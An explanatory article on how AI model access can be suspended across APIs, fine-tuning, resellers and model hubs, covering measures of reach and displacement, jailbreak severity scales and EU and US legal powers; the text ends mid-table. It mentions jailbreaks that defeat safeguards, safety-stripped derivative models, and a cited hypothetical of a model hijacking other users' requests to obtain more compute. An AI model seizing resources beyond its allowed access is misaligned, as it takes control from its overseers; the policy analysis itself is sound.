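# Suspending access to AI models: fine-tuning services, API tiers and hosted downloads

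## How people reach a model, and who can cut each route

Suspending access to an AI model means closing one or more of the routes by which people use it, with the intention of reopening them later. A company can suspend a model it runs, a website that distributes model files can stop offering one, and a government can order either to act. The reason may be a newly found way around a model's safeguards, a wave of accounts using the model for fraud, or a government's concern about national security. A suspension can apply to a single model and leave the same company's other models available. Its effect depends on which route it closes and, above all, on who holds the model file.

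### What a model is, and how it reaches people

A model that writes text or computer code is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. The largest version of Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta released in 2022, has 120 billion weights. Anyone who has a model's weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model and alter it.

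ChatGPT gives people access to a hosted model, which runs on computers that its provider, OpenAI, controls. The user's question goes to those computers and only the answer comes back, so the user never handles the model's weights. Software can also send questions, through an interface called an API. For instance, a shop's help-desk program may pass each customer's complaint to a hosted model and show the reply. Cloud companies resell this kind of access. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a service called Bedrock, where customers can use models from several developers on one bill.

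Providers often give some accounts more access than others, and each level is called an access tier. In June 2026 the US developer Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

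Some providers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. An insurer that wants letters in its house style might upload several hundred old ones. The provider trains a hosted model, called the base model, on those letters and runs the resulting version for the insurer. The insurer still never holds the weights of either model.

Developers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, publish the weights for anyone to download. People usually find these models on a model hub, a website that stores and distributes the files. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, which by its own count had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). A hub can gate a model by requiring users to ask for access or accept conditions before they download it. It can also block downloads altogether, as Hugging Face did in 2022 with GPT-4chan,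 a model trained on posts from the forum 4chan.

Downloaders then train models further, merge them or compress them to fit smaller machines, and many publish the results, known as derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the resulting family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In the paper's snapshot, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen descended directly from IBM's original, thirteen of them compressed versions and five further trained, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own. Many of the 146 came from outside developers, under account names that IBM does not control.

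### A service and a copy

Nearly every difference between suspensions exists because a provider can stop a service it runs but cannot recall a file that other people already have.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without knowing how it works. A developer that only lends out the tool can cancel a user's access. Once the developer hands over the information, it cannot take the file back if the model turns out to be more dangerous than it looked, or stop the first recipients from giving it to others.

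Meta withdrew its public demonstration of Galactica after three days, according to *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers can restrict models after release. But the weights stayed available. In July 2026, more than three years later, Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page still had instructions for running the model on one's own machine and listed 701 downloads in the previous month.

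Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. If a model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, they advise turning to hubs, hosting companies and others downstream, since the developer can no longer shut it off. Fixes are also harder to deliver to open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model depends on users adopting the new version.

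Some cases blur this distinction. Shevlane noted that a developer could ship a model that works only with a time-limited licence key, which would allow a kind of recall, but thought such locks less secure than keeping the model in the cloud. Tse and colleagues mention newer schemes that encrypt the weights, but add that nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models. The biggest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, so many people will use them through a company that has both and can cut off access to its service. A provider controls access to a hosted model only while it keeps the weights to itself. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful about partners who hold the weights, and say that their whole set of measures is largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

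### Structured access and the release debates

These arguments grew out of a dispute over how to publish models. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, because it thought the smaller versions were less useful for purposes like writing fake news. Shevlane did not count this as control over use, because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloads it can still change it. Microsoft researchers tried another partial restriction with DialoGPT, a chatbot they thought gave offensive replies too often. They published the model without the last piece of code that produces text, but users could find a substitute online.

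Shevlane described GPT-3 (2020) as an early case of structured access. The term means a controlled interaction between a user and a model that limits both what the user may do and the user's ability to remove those limits by altering or rebuilding the model. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own machines, approved applications one by one, monitored how customers used the API, and could block those who broke the rules.

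One objection to letting developers control access is that it concentrates power in them. Shevlane answered that free downloads let each person use a model as they like but give them no say in how anyone else uses it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. In 2022 no such body existed to set those terms, and developers decide them until one does.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) also calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Developers now use several levels in sequence. In August 2026, Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights last. Z.AI could have withdrawn access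 at any stage before it published the weights.

### The routes and their switches

The table takes the eight common routes one at a time and assumes that whoever holds the switch closes that route alone.

| Route | Who holds the switch | What stops | What goes on running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product, such as ChatGPT | The provider | Conversations with the model on the provider's site and apps | The API, the resellers, the provider's other models |
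| API | The provider | Requests from customers' software, and the products that depend on them | The chat product, and the resellers unless they act too |
| API through a cloud reseller | The reseller, on its own dates or at the provider's request | Requests through that cloud | The provider's own API, and other clouds |
| Restricted tier | The provider | Use by accounts in that tier | The general version, even if it shares the same underlying model |
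| Fine-tuning job | The provider or reseller that does the training | New training runs | Fine-tuned models that customers already use |
| Finished fine-tuned model | The provider or reseller that hosts it | Requests to that one model | The base model; the customer also keeps its training examples |
| Hub download | The hub, or the developer whose account published the files | New downloads from that page | Every copy already downloaded, and derivatives on other pages |
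| Copy on a private machine | The owner of the machine | That copy | Every other copy |

When a model is sold through a reseller, both the reseller and the developer can play a part in cutting off access. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle* page, retirement dates on Bedrock may differ from the developer's, and only Bedrock's dates apply there. For one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS instead follows OpenAI's terms, including OpenAI's right to withdraw a model faster for safety or compliance reasons. In an emergency, the developer may ask the reseller to cut off access. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 on a US government order, AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

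The effect of suspending fine-tuning depends on whether the provider only stops new fine-tuning or also withdraws existing models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page describes the first approach. Between May 2026 and January 2027, the company is ending self-serve fine-tuning in steps, but customers keep their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models underneath. AWS has a similar rule. Once it schedules a base model for retirement, customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on it, but existing deployments keep working until the retirement date. Withdrawing a base model therefore affects more users, because it also removes every fine-tuned version on that host.

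The table leaves out companies that download an open-weight model and sell access to it through their own API. To the customer, this looks like any other hosted model. Each host can cut off only its own customers, so a developer that wants to take an open-weight model out of circulation has to persuade each host separately. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can also strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for people without that skill to download. These modified models, which no longer decline harmful requests, have their own pages, so closing the original developer's page doesn't remove them.

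### Suspension, retirement and shutdown

Providers routinely retire models, and to users a planned retirement looks much like a suspension because requests start to fail. The two differ in the notice given and in what happens afterwards. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but it may give only about two weeks for a preview model. It emails affected customers and recommends a replacement. In June 2026, for example, it announced that the first GPT-5 would leave the API on 11 December, with GPT-5.6 Sol as its replacement. A retired model is not expected to return, although OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep one.

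A suspension comes with little or no notice, responds to a particular problem, and ends when that problem is resolved. For example, Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own products on 1 July 2026, less than three weeks after the company withdrew it. A withdrawal with no stated end is a removal, even if the announcement calls it a suspension. OpenAI's minimum notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", in which case it promises only as much notice as it can reasonably give.

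Full shutdown is the most severe measure. O'Brien and colleagues use the term to cover removing a model from the market (possibly along with earlier versions), cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its data, and banning redeployment until independent reviewers approve. They also describe four milder kinds of measure, which restrict particular users, how often the model can be used, its features, or the purposes it may serve. They argue for the milder kinds because a shutdown breaks every application that relies on the model and could cost lives in some industries. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after sixteen hours, and Galactica was online for three days, so little had come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to act once thousands of products relied on their models.

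### Speed, reach and evasion

Three measures make it possible to compare a ban on some accounts with the deletion of a file.

Speed is the time from the decision by a company, hub or government to the closure of a route, not counting any earlier period when the problem went unnoticed. When one decision closes several routes, each has its own time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the arrival of the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The timeline in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) shows the AWS notice at 01:26 UTC the next day, about four hours later. Access on Bedrock may have ended somewhat before or after that notice. OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning, a business decision with no emergency behind it, takes eight months from first step to last.

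Reach is the share of the targeted use that a measure stops. The targeted use may be a small part of all use of the model. If a provider bans a group of accounts because together they send 10,000 fraudulent requests a day, and 9,000 of those requests stop, the reach is 90 per cent, even if millions of other requests continue.

Evasion is what comes back by another route. Displacement expresses it as a share of the use that the measure cut off. Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,000 requests reappear, some from new accounts and some on a rival's model. Displacement is then one third, and the lasting effect is

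reach × (1 − displacement) = 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6,

or 60 per cent of the original target. Displacement does not always involve breaking a rule. A law-abiding customer who moves to a competitor after a suspension also counts as displaced, and a government that wanted only to stop a particular capability from spreading may care about that customer's move as much as a fraudster's.

A provider can measure reach on its own service fairly well because every request passes through its machines. It can detect evasion only when the user returns through a route it runs. Nobody can measure the reach of open-weight models this way. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one machine may fetch the same file many times, and one downloaded copy may serve thousands of people or none. Even the number of derivatives is uncertain. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives.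 Hugging Face, in an August 2026 report that Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 on its own site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. A hub trying to remove every Qwen derivative would have to check more than a thousand new ones a week, and its list would not include copies held elsewhere.

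## Choosing which route to close

A provider, hub or government that wants to stop a harmful use of a model does best to close the route that carries the use and leave the others open. Five questions lead to the choice:

1. What harm does it fear?
2. Who would cause the harm?
3. Which route do those people use?
4. Could they do the same with another model?
5. Who else would lose access?

Whether a rate limit helps depends on the kind of harm. Fraud and propaganda do damage roughly in proportion to their volume, so capping requests per hour reduces it. A single design for a dangerous pathogen may be enough to cause harm, and the user would already have it by the time a cap took effect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering outputs to block biological and chemical designs, and limiting the rate of output to reduce misinformation.

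If a few identifiable accounts cause the harm, the provider can ban them. If it cannot tell the culprits from its other customers, it has to limit access to accounts it trusts. People who reach the model through another company's app are hard to identify, and O'Brien and colleagues think that doing so may require identity checks and shared data. Sometimes no customer is at fault. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model with internet access hijacks other users' requests to get itself more computing power, and the problem continues after the provider has cut off everyone except a few essential customers.

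The provider of a hosted model can see from its logs which of its routes harmful requests come through. If fraudsters are using the ordinary chat product, halting fine-tuning will not stop them, however worrying fine-tuning may be in general.

Closing a route also achieves little if people can get the same help from another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. The comparison did not measure how good the help would be, so if Fable 5 had a capability that the other models lacked, closing the route to it would still be worthwhile.

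Restrictions on cyber tasks affect security staff most, since they ask a model for many of the same things as attackers do. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's Talos security research group, Bianco (2026) complains that more restricted models hamper teams responding to an attack, while their adversaries work without constraints. For customers such as emergency services, O'Brien and colleagues advise agreeing in advance on a contractual fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

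### Measures short of withdrawal

*Deployment Corrections* (2023) was the first full statement of the idea that a provider can restrict a released model to varying degrees. It lists twenty measures, four of which are forms of shutdown. The table groups the other sixteen.

| What the provider restricts | Measures on the menu | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Ban accounts or groups; keep only an approved list | The banned accounts, or everyone off the list |
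| Frequency | Cap prompts, the model's calls to other software, the number of users, or the number of applications | Heavy users first |
| Features | Shorten the text the model can handle at once; reset long sessions; stop fine-tuning or withdraw particular fine-tuned models; filter outputs; train a capability out; limit how many users one running copy serves; limit what the model does unprompted | Anyone who relies on the feature |
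| Purposes | Forbid high-stakes uses; offer narrower versions; cut the model off from outside tools | Customers in those fields, and those whose products use the tools |

Providers can combine these measures. For instance, outside auditors might keep the right to fine-tune a model while everyone else loses it.

Two more invented cases in the paper show that exempting an approved list of customers from a restriction helps only while the provider can be sure who is using their accounts. In the first, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and journalists discover that agents running on its model are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, and lifts it some months later, after identifying the culprits. In the second, people use a leaked rival model to write prompts that defeat a company's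 filters faster than it can repair them. The company considers keeping its trusted customers connected, but fears that attackers could use the leaked model to break into those accounts too, so it withdraws its model entirely.

A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that such measures depend on thresholds for when to use them and on continuous logging and monitoring. Developers now publish safety frameworks that set out how they will keep the risks of their strongest models acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such a framework.

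Thresholds remain a weak point in AI companies' frameworks. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU. It judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

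The vagueness has causes besides reluctance. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body the leading developers set up in 2023, points out that an advanced hacking capability today may be routine defensive practice later, and that attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. The Forum's earlier *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) left open which baseline to use when measuring added risk. A model may add a great deal of risk compared with a search engine but none compared with a rival's current model.

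OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes that contain models during research to protection against misuse after release. Anthropic was more specific in June 2026, promising to start putting preliminary fixes in place as soon as it confirms a case of the most severe kind and to have a team watching for reports around the clock. That promise does not commit Anthropic to withdrawing a model from customers at a stated level of harm.

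### How much harmful use a closure stops

The calculation of lasting effect for one measure extends to several routes by adding them up:

harmful use stopped = sum over routes of (share of harmful use on that route) × (fraction closed) × (1 − displacement)

Take a provider with the following figures, all of them invented. Fine-tuned models carry 10 per cent of the harmful use of its models and the API carries 70 per cent. If the provider closes its fine-tuning service completely, existing fine-tuned models included, and 60 per cent of the harmful use moves elsewhere, it stops

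0.10 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4 per cent.

If it closes half of the API and 30 per cent of the use it cuts off moves elsewhere, it stops

0.70 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.245, or 24.5 per cent.

The formula multiplies three factors, so halving any one of them halves the answer. The provider chooses the fraction to close and can estimate the share from its logs, but displacement is largely a guess because the provider can't see much of it. The next table varies one input at a time for the API closure. The ranges are also invented, but they reflect how uncertain each input is.

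| Input | Range | Harmful use stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Share carried by the API | 60 to 80% | 21 to 28% |
| Fraction of the API closed | 40 to 60% | 19.6 to 29.4% |
| Displacement | 10 to 90% | 31.5% down to 3.5% |

Displacement has by far the largest effect on the result, and small errors in estimating it matter more when it is already high. A rise from 80 to 90 per cent halves the amount of use stopped, whereas a rise from 10 to 20 per cent reduces it by only a ninth.

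Each route's share of harmful use matters more than displacement when choosing between the two. Closing fine-tuning would stop at most 10 per cent of the harmful use, even if nobody found an alternative. Closing half of the API would stop more than that unless more than about 71 per cent of the harmful use it blocked moved elsewhere.

Adding the two closures together gives 28.5 per cent, which is probably too low because some people who lose fine-tuning would move to the same provider's API and find part of it closed. Suppose two-thirds of the displaced fine-tuning use would have gone there, and half of those users find their route closed and give up. Displacement from fine-tuning then falls from 60 to 40 per cent, and closing fine-tuning stops 6 per cent instead of 4.

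The formula leaves out legitimate customers, so the provider has to count them separately. Suppose closing fine-tuning interrupts 2 per cent of legitimate use and closing half of the API interrupts 40 per cent. Closing fine-tuning then stops two percentage points of harmful use for each point of legitimate use interrupted, against 0.6 for the API. The API closure stops six times as much harmful use but interrupts 20 times as much legitimate use. The formula also treats every harmful use as equally serious. A provider that fears one catastrophic request more than thousands of scam emails should weight the shares by expected harm before multiplying.

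### Rating a way round the safeguards

A provider often learns of a weakness before anyone has done harm with it, and then it has no harmful use to count. The usual case is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic observed that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defence, it was drafting a scale with four criteria:

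- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, weaker AI models among them.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack. A jailbreak that works on the first prompt scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
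- Discoverability: how easily someone could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft with five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The total score on the four criteria sets a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

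Raters may raise the provisional level but not lower it. The draft gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model does the same thing. Scores therefore need a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

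This criterion is also closely related to displacement. If widely available models can already do what a jailbreak unlocks, the jailbreak gives an attacker little extra help, and withdrawing the model does little to stop them. The June 2026 order was based on a report in which a jailbroken Fable 5 found flaws. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same flaws, which would put that jailbreak near the bottom of the scale.

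### Can a severity score trigger a withdrawal?

Anthropic says it will use the scale to calibrate its response. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. But none of the four criteria covers whether an attack is under way, so the score doesn't reflect part of what makes that example urgent.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts matching the response to severity but proposes that the government do the rating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would run a standing process with the National Security Agency to take in reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and rate it.

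CNAS also has four criteria for rating jailbreaks. Universality and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks" covers how dangerous the released material is. Depth, which has no counterpart in Anthropic's list, is whether the jailbreak keeps working beyond a single reply, in a long conversation or a task that the model carries out by itself. As the rating rises, the response moves from patching the jailbreak to wider changes in the safeguards, then to identity checks, and then to cutting off public access.

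The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's scale comes from people who have worked with severity scores for ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article from summer 2026, compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US federal agencies long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, but the government has since replaced that rule with a procedure that considers more factors. The article cites research that found picking flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than picking them at random.

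CVSS does not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. According to the article, Anthropic's criteria are a solid foundation but will probably have the same gap. A jailbreak gets the same score in a customer-service chatbot, where it may be a nuisance, as in a model that can change a company's live systems, where it may be an emergency.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that researchers have put a lot of effort into testing capabilities that never became practical threats. It recommends assessing attackers' circumstances and the likely impact as well as what a model can do.

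Resilient Cyber also doubts that companies should own the scale on which their models are rated, and would rather a body such as the security foundation OWASP maintained it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS that grades jailbreaks by capability gained, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). This goes only part of the way towards independent control, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft founded the forum, so the companies being assessed still write the rules.

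These objections suggest using the score to rank reports and decide which ones need attention overnight, but not as an automatic trigger for withdrawing a model. A score of zero is a good reason to leave a model running, because it means attackers could do the same without it. A high score is a weaker reason to withdraw one, because the provider would still have to ask whether anyone is using the jailbreak, whether a narrower measure would stop them, and who depends on the model.

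### Acting early or waiting

The argument for acting on thin evidence is that some failures do their damage before anyone can investigate. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Other harms cannot be reversed. Disabling a user's account does not retrieve a pathogen design the user has already circulated, although new restrictions may prevent another from being released. In the paper's case of the hijacked requests, the night team finishes its analysis at 5 am, while the chief executive is asleep, and shuts the model down on its own authority because the danger is large and the cause is unknown.

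False alarms do harm beyond the outage. Staff who see too many of them begin to assume that every alarm is false. Customers may move to a competitor that takes fewer precautions and end up using a less safe model. Cybersecurity investigators sometimes leave an intruder connected for a while to learn who it is and what it wants.

Early evidence can also look different on closer inspection. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw the findings behind the June order, said the prompts supported defensive work.

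Withdrawing a model whenever someone finds a jailbreak would be unworkable because it would leave few leading models available. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request.

Part of the disagreement disappears once the size of the measure enters the calculation. Closing a route on an unconfirmed report is worth it when

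(chance that the report is right) × (harm expected while checking it) × (share of the harm stopped) > cost of closing.

If the report to the invented provider is right, 20 units of harm would occur during the days needed to check it. Closing half of the API would do 1 unit of harm to legitimate users, and closing fine-tuning, which interrupts a twentieth as much legitimate use, would do 0.05. The API closure would prevent 24.5 per cent of the 20 units, or 4.9, so it is worthwhile only if the report has at least a 20 per cent chance of being right. The fine-tuning closure would prevent 4 per cent, or 0.8 units, so it is worthwhile if that chance is at least about 6 per cent. If the report has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the provider should close fine-tuning at once and leave the API open while it checks.

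O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. This policy is similar, though they reach it without the arithmetic.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If the possible harm is 200 units instead of 20, closing the API is worthwhile from a 2 per cent chance, and almost any credible report would justify it. People who fear a catastrophe and people who expect a burst of fraud can therefore reasonably reach different decisions from the same thin evidence. Faster checking makes the disagreement matter less, because it reduces the harm from waiting and shortens any mistaken closure. This is a practical reason to have testers ready before a report arrives, as CNAS proposes.

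Reopening needs a rule as well. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has demonstrably caused, or could cause, a catastrophic failure. If the same bar applied after an unconfirmed report, the route would stay closed until someone proved the model safe, which may be impossible. A provider that closes a route before a report is confirmed can avoid this by setting a date on which the route reopens unless the evidence of danger has held up.

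## Who may order a suspension, and with how much notice

A provider can switch off its own hosted model at any time, limited only by its promises to customers. A hub has almost as much freedom to remove the files it stores, and some laws require it to remove material after a complaint. To suspend access, a government usually has to order a provider or hub to act under a law that covers the case, and the company may then contest the order in court.

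### Providers and their promises

Providers promise notice only for planned retirements. OpenAI decides for itself when safety or compliance justifies less notice than its usual minimum. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The dates both companies publish show how much notice customers actually get.

| Model | Minimum notice | Announced | Shut-off date | Notice given |
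|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 months | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 6 months | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 cyber preview | About 2 weeks | 5 November 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 88 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 days | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

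GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are neither previews nor specialised variants, yet their users got three months' notice, half the minimum, and OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule. An insurer whose letter-writing model was built on GPT-4.1 has the same three months. Providers can also change the minimum. Anthropic promised at least six months in an earlier version of *Model Deprecations*.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic states no safety exception, but this gives its customers little extra protection because a suspension does not count as a retirement. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks in June 2026, even though Anthropic lists 9 June 2027 as its earliest retirement date.

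Dates can vary even within one cloud company. AWS sets its own dates for Claude on Bedrock but follows Anthropic's dates on another of its services, the Claude Platform. Anthropic emails only customers with active deployments on its own API and tells other customers to check for themselves.

Neither company's policy describes an appeal. A customer could sue if its contract promised more, but a lawsuit would not restore access to a model within hours. The customer's remaining option is the fallback that O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on in advance.

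### Hubs and removal on notice

A hub can take down a file under its own terms of service and content policy, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan. It has less choice about some material because of legal requirements.

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024. Anyone may notify a host that it is storing illegal content, explaining where the content is and why it is illegal. Once the host knows of illegal content, it must act "expeditiously" or lose its protection from liability. The Act sets no deadline in hours. Courts and national authorities can also send removal orders under other laws, and the host must report what it did about them.

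Appeals come after the removal. The host must give the uploader its reasons, and all platforms except small ones must also accept complaints for at least six months and deal with certified bodies that settle disputes out of court.

These duties cover only content that breaks EU or national law, such as images of child abuse. A model stripped of its refusals is usually lawful even if somebody could use it to commit a crime, so a host has no duty to remove it just because someone reports it as dangerous. The Act also does not require a host to search its site for further copies.

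The US Take It Down Act is faster and much narrower, covering intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule. The Act gives uploaders no procedure to get an image restored, and it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith.

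The Act applies to images and not to the models that generate them, so if a model's page displays a sample image of a real person, the site must remove the image within two days but can keep the model. The Act may not cover every hub, because the removal duty falls mainly on services that primarily provide a forum for users' content. A site for sharing generated pictures fits that description better than one that mostly stores code and model files.

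A developer might use the older notice system in US copyright law to get leaked weights taken down. A host that removes the file promptly avoids liability. The uploader can then object, and the host must restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training process, not an author, sets the numbers.

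### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The Commission has been able to enforce this part of the Act since 2 August 2026. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request steps to reduce a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on withdrawal does not include that condition, though any request must be "necessary and appropriate".

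A "request" here is close to an order, because a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

In an emergency, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the European Commission to order interim measures before it opens a case. These may include keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must have made a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act.

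Because interim measures require an infringement, discovering a dangerous ability in a model would not justify them if the provider had met all its obligations. The Commission could probably still find a breach, because providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a serious failure suggests that they did so badly. Finding one would be harder for models that were on the market before August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply.

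The regulation sets no minimum notice for interim measures. The Commission must normally give a provider at least ten working days to comment before imposing a measure, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. If it then seeks a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and can ask to see the Commission's file from that point. The provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts within two months, but the measure stays in force meanwhile unless a court suspends it.

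All of this also applies to open-weight models supplied by a business. The definition that Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces covers any supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so it includes a company's free download but probably not a hobbyist's derivative.

A recall of an open-weight model is harder to define. The Act defines a withdrawal as a measure aimed at stopping an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall aims to get a system back from those who have it, take it out of service or disable its use. Both definitions cover AI systems, the products built on models, but Article 93 uses the same terms for models without adapting them.

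For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are much the same, because ending access in the EU leaves users there with nothing to return. For an open-weight model, a withdrawal would mean deleting the provider's download pages. A recall would have to reach people who already hold the weights, and sending a file back does not remove it from the sender's machine. The provider could ask companies it knows are using the model to stop and, if the model was gated, could also contact the accounts that requested it. Because a recall is defined by its aim, these steps would arguably count as one even if most copies went on running.

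A Commission decision might also strengthen hubs' duties. Once a model is barred from the EU market, its files are arguably illegal content under the Digital Services Act, so a hub that received a notice about them would have to act. A court would need to confirm this interpretation.

### Bills in the US Congress

As of early December 2026, the US has no federal statute written for withdrawing a dangerous model. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on a disputed legal basis. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of those powers on a particular frontier model.

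Four proposals would create a dedicated power to order suspensions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The fourth, from July, is covered in a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

| Proposal | Who could act | What they could do | Status |
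|---|---|---|---|
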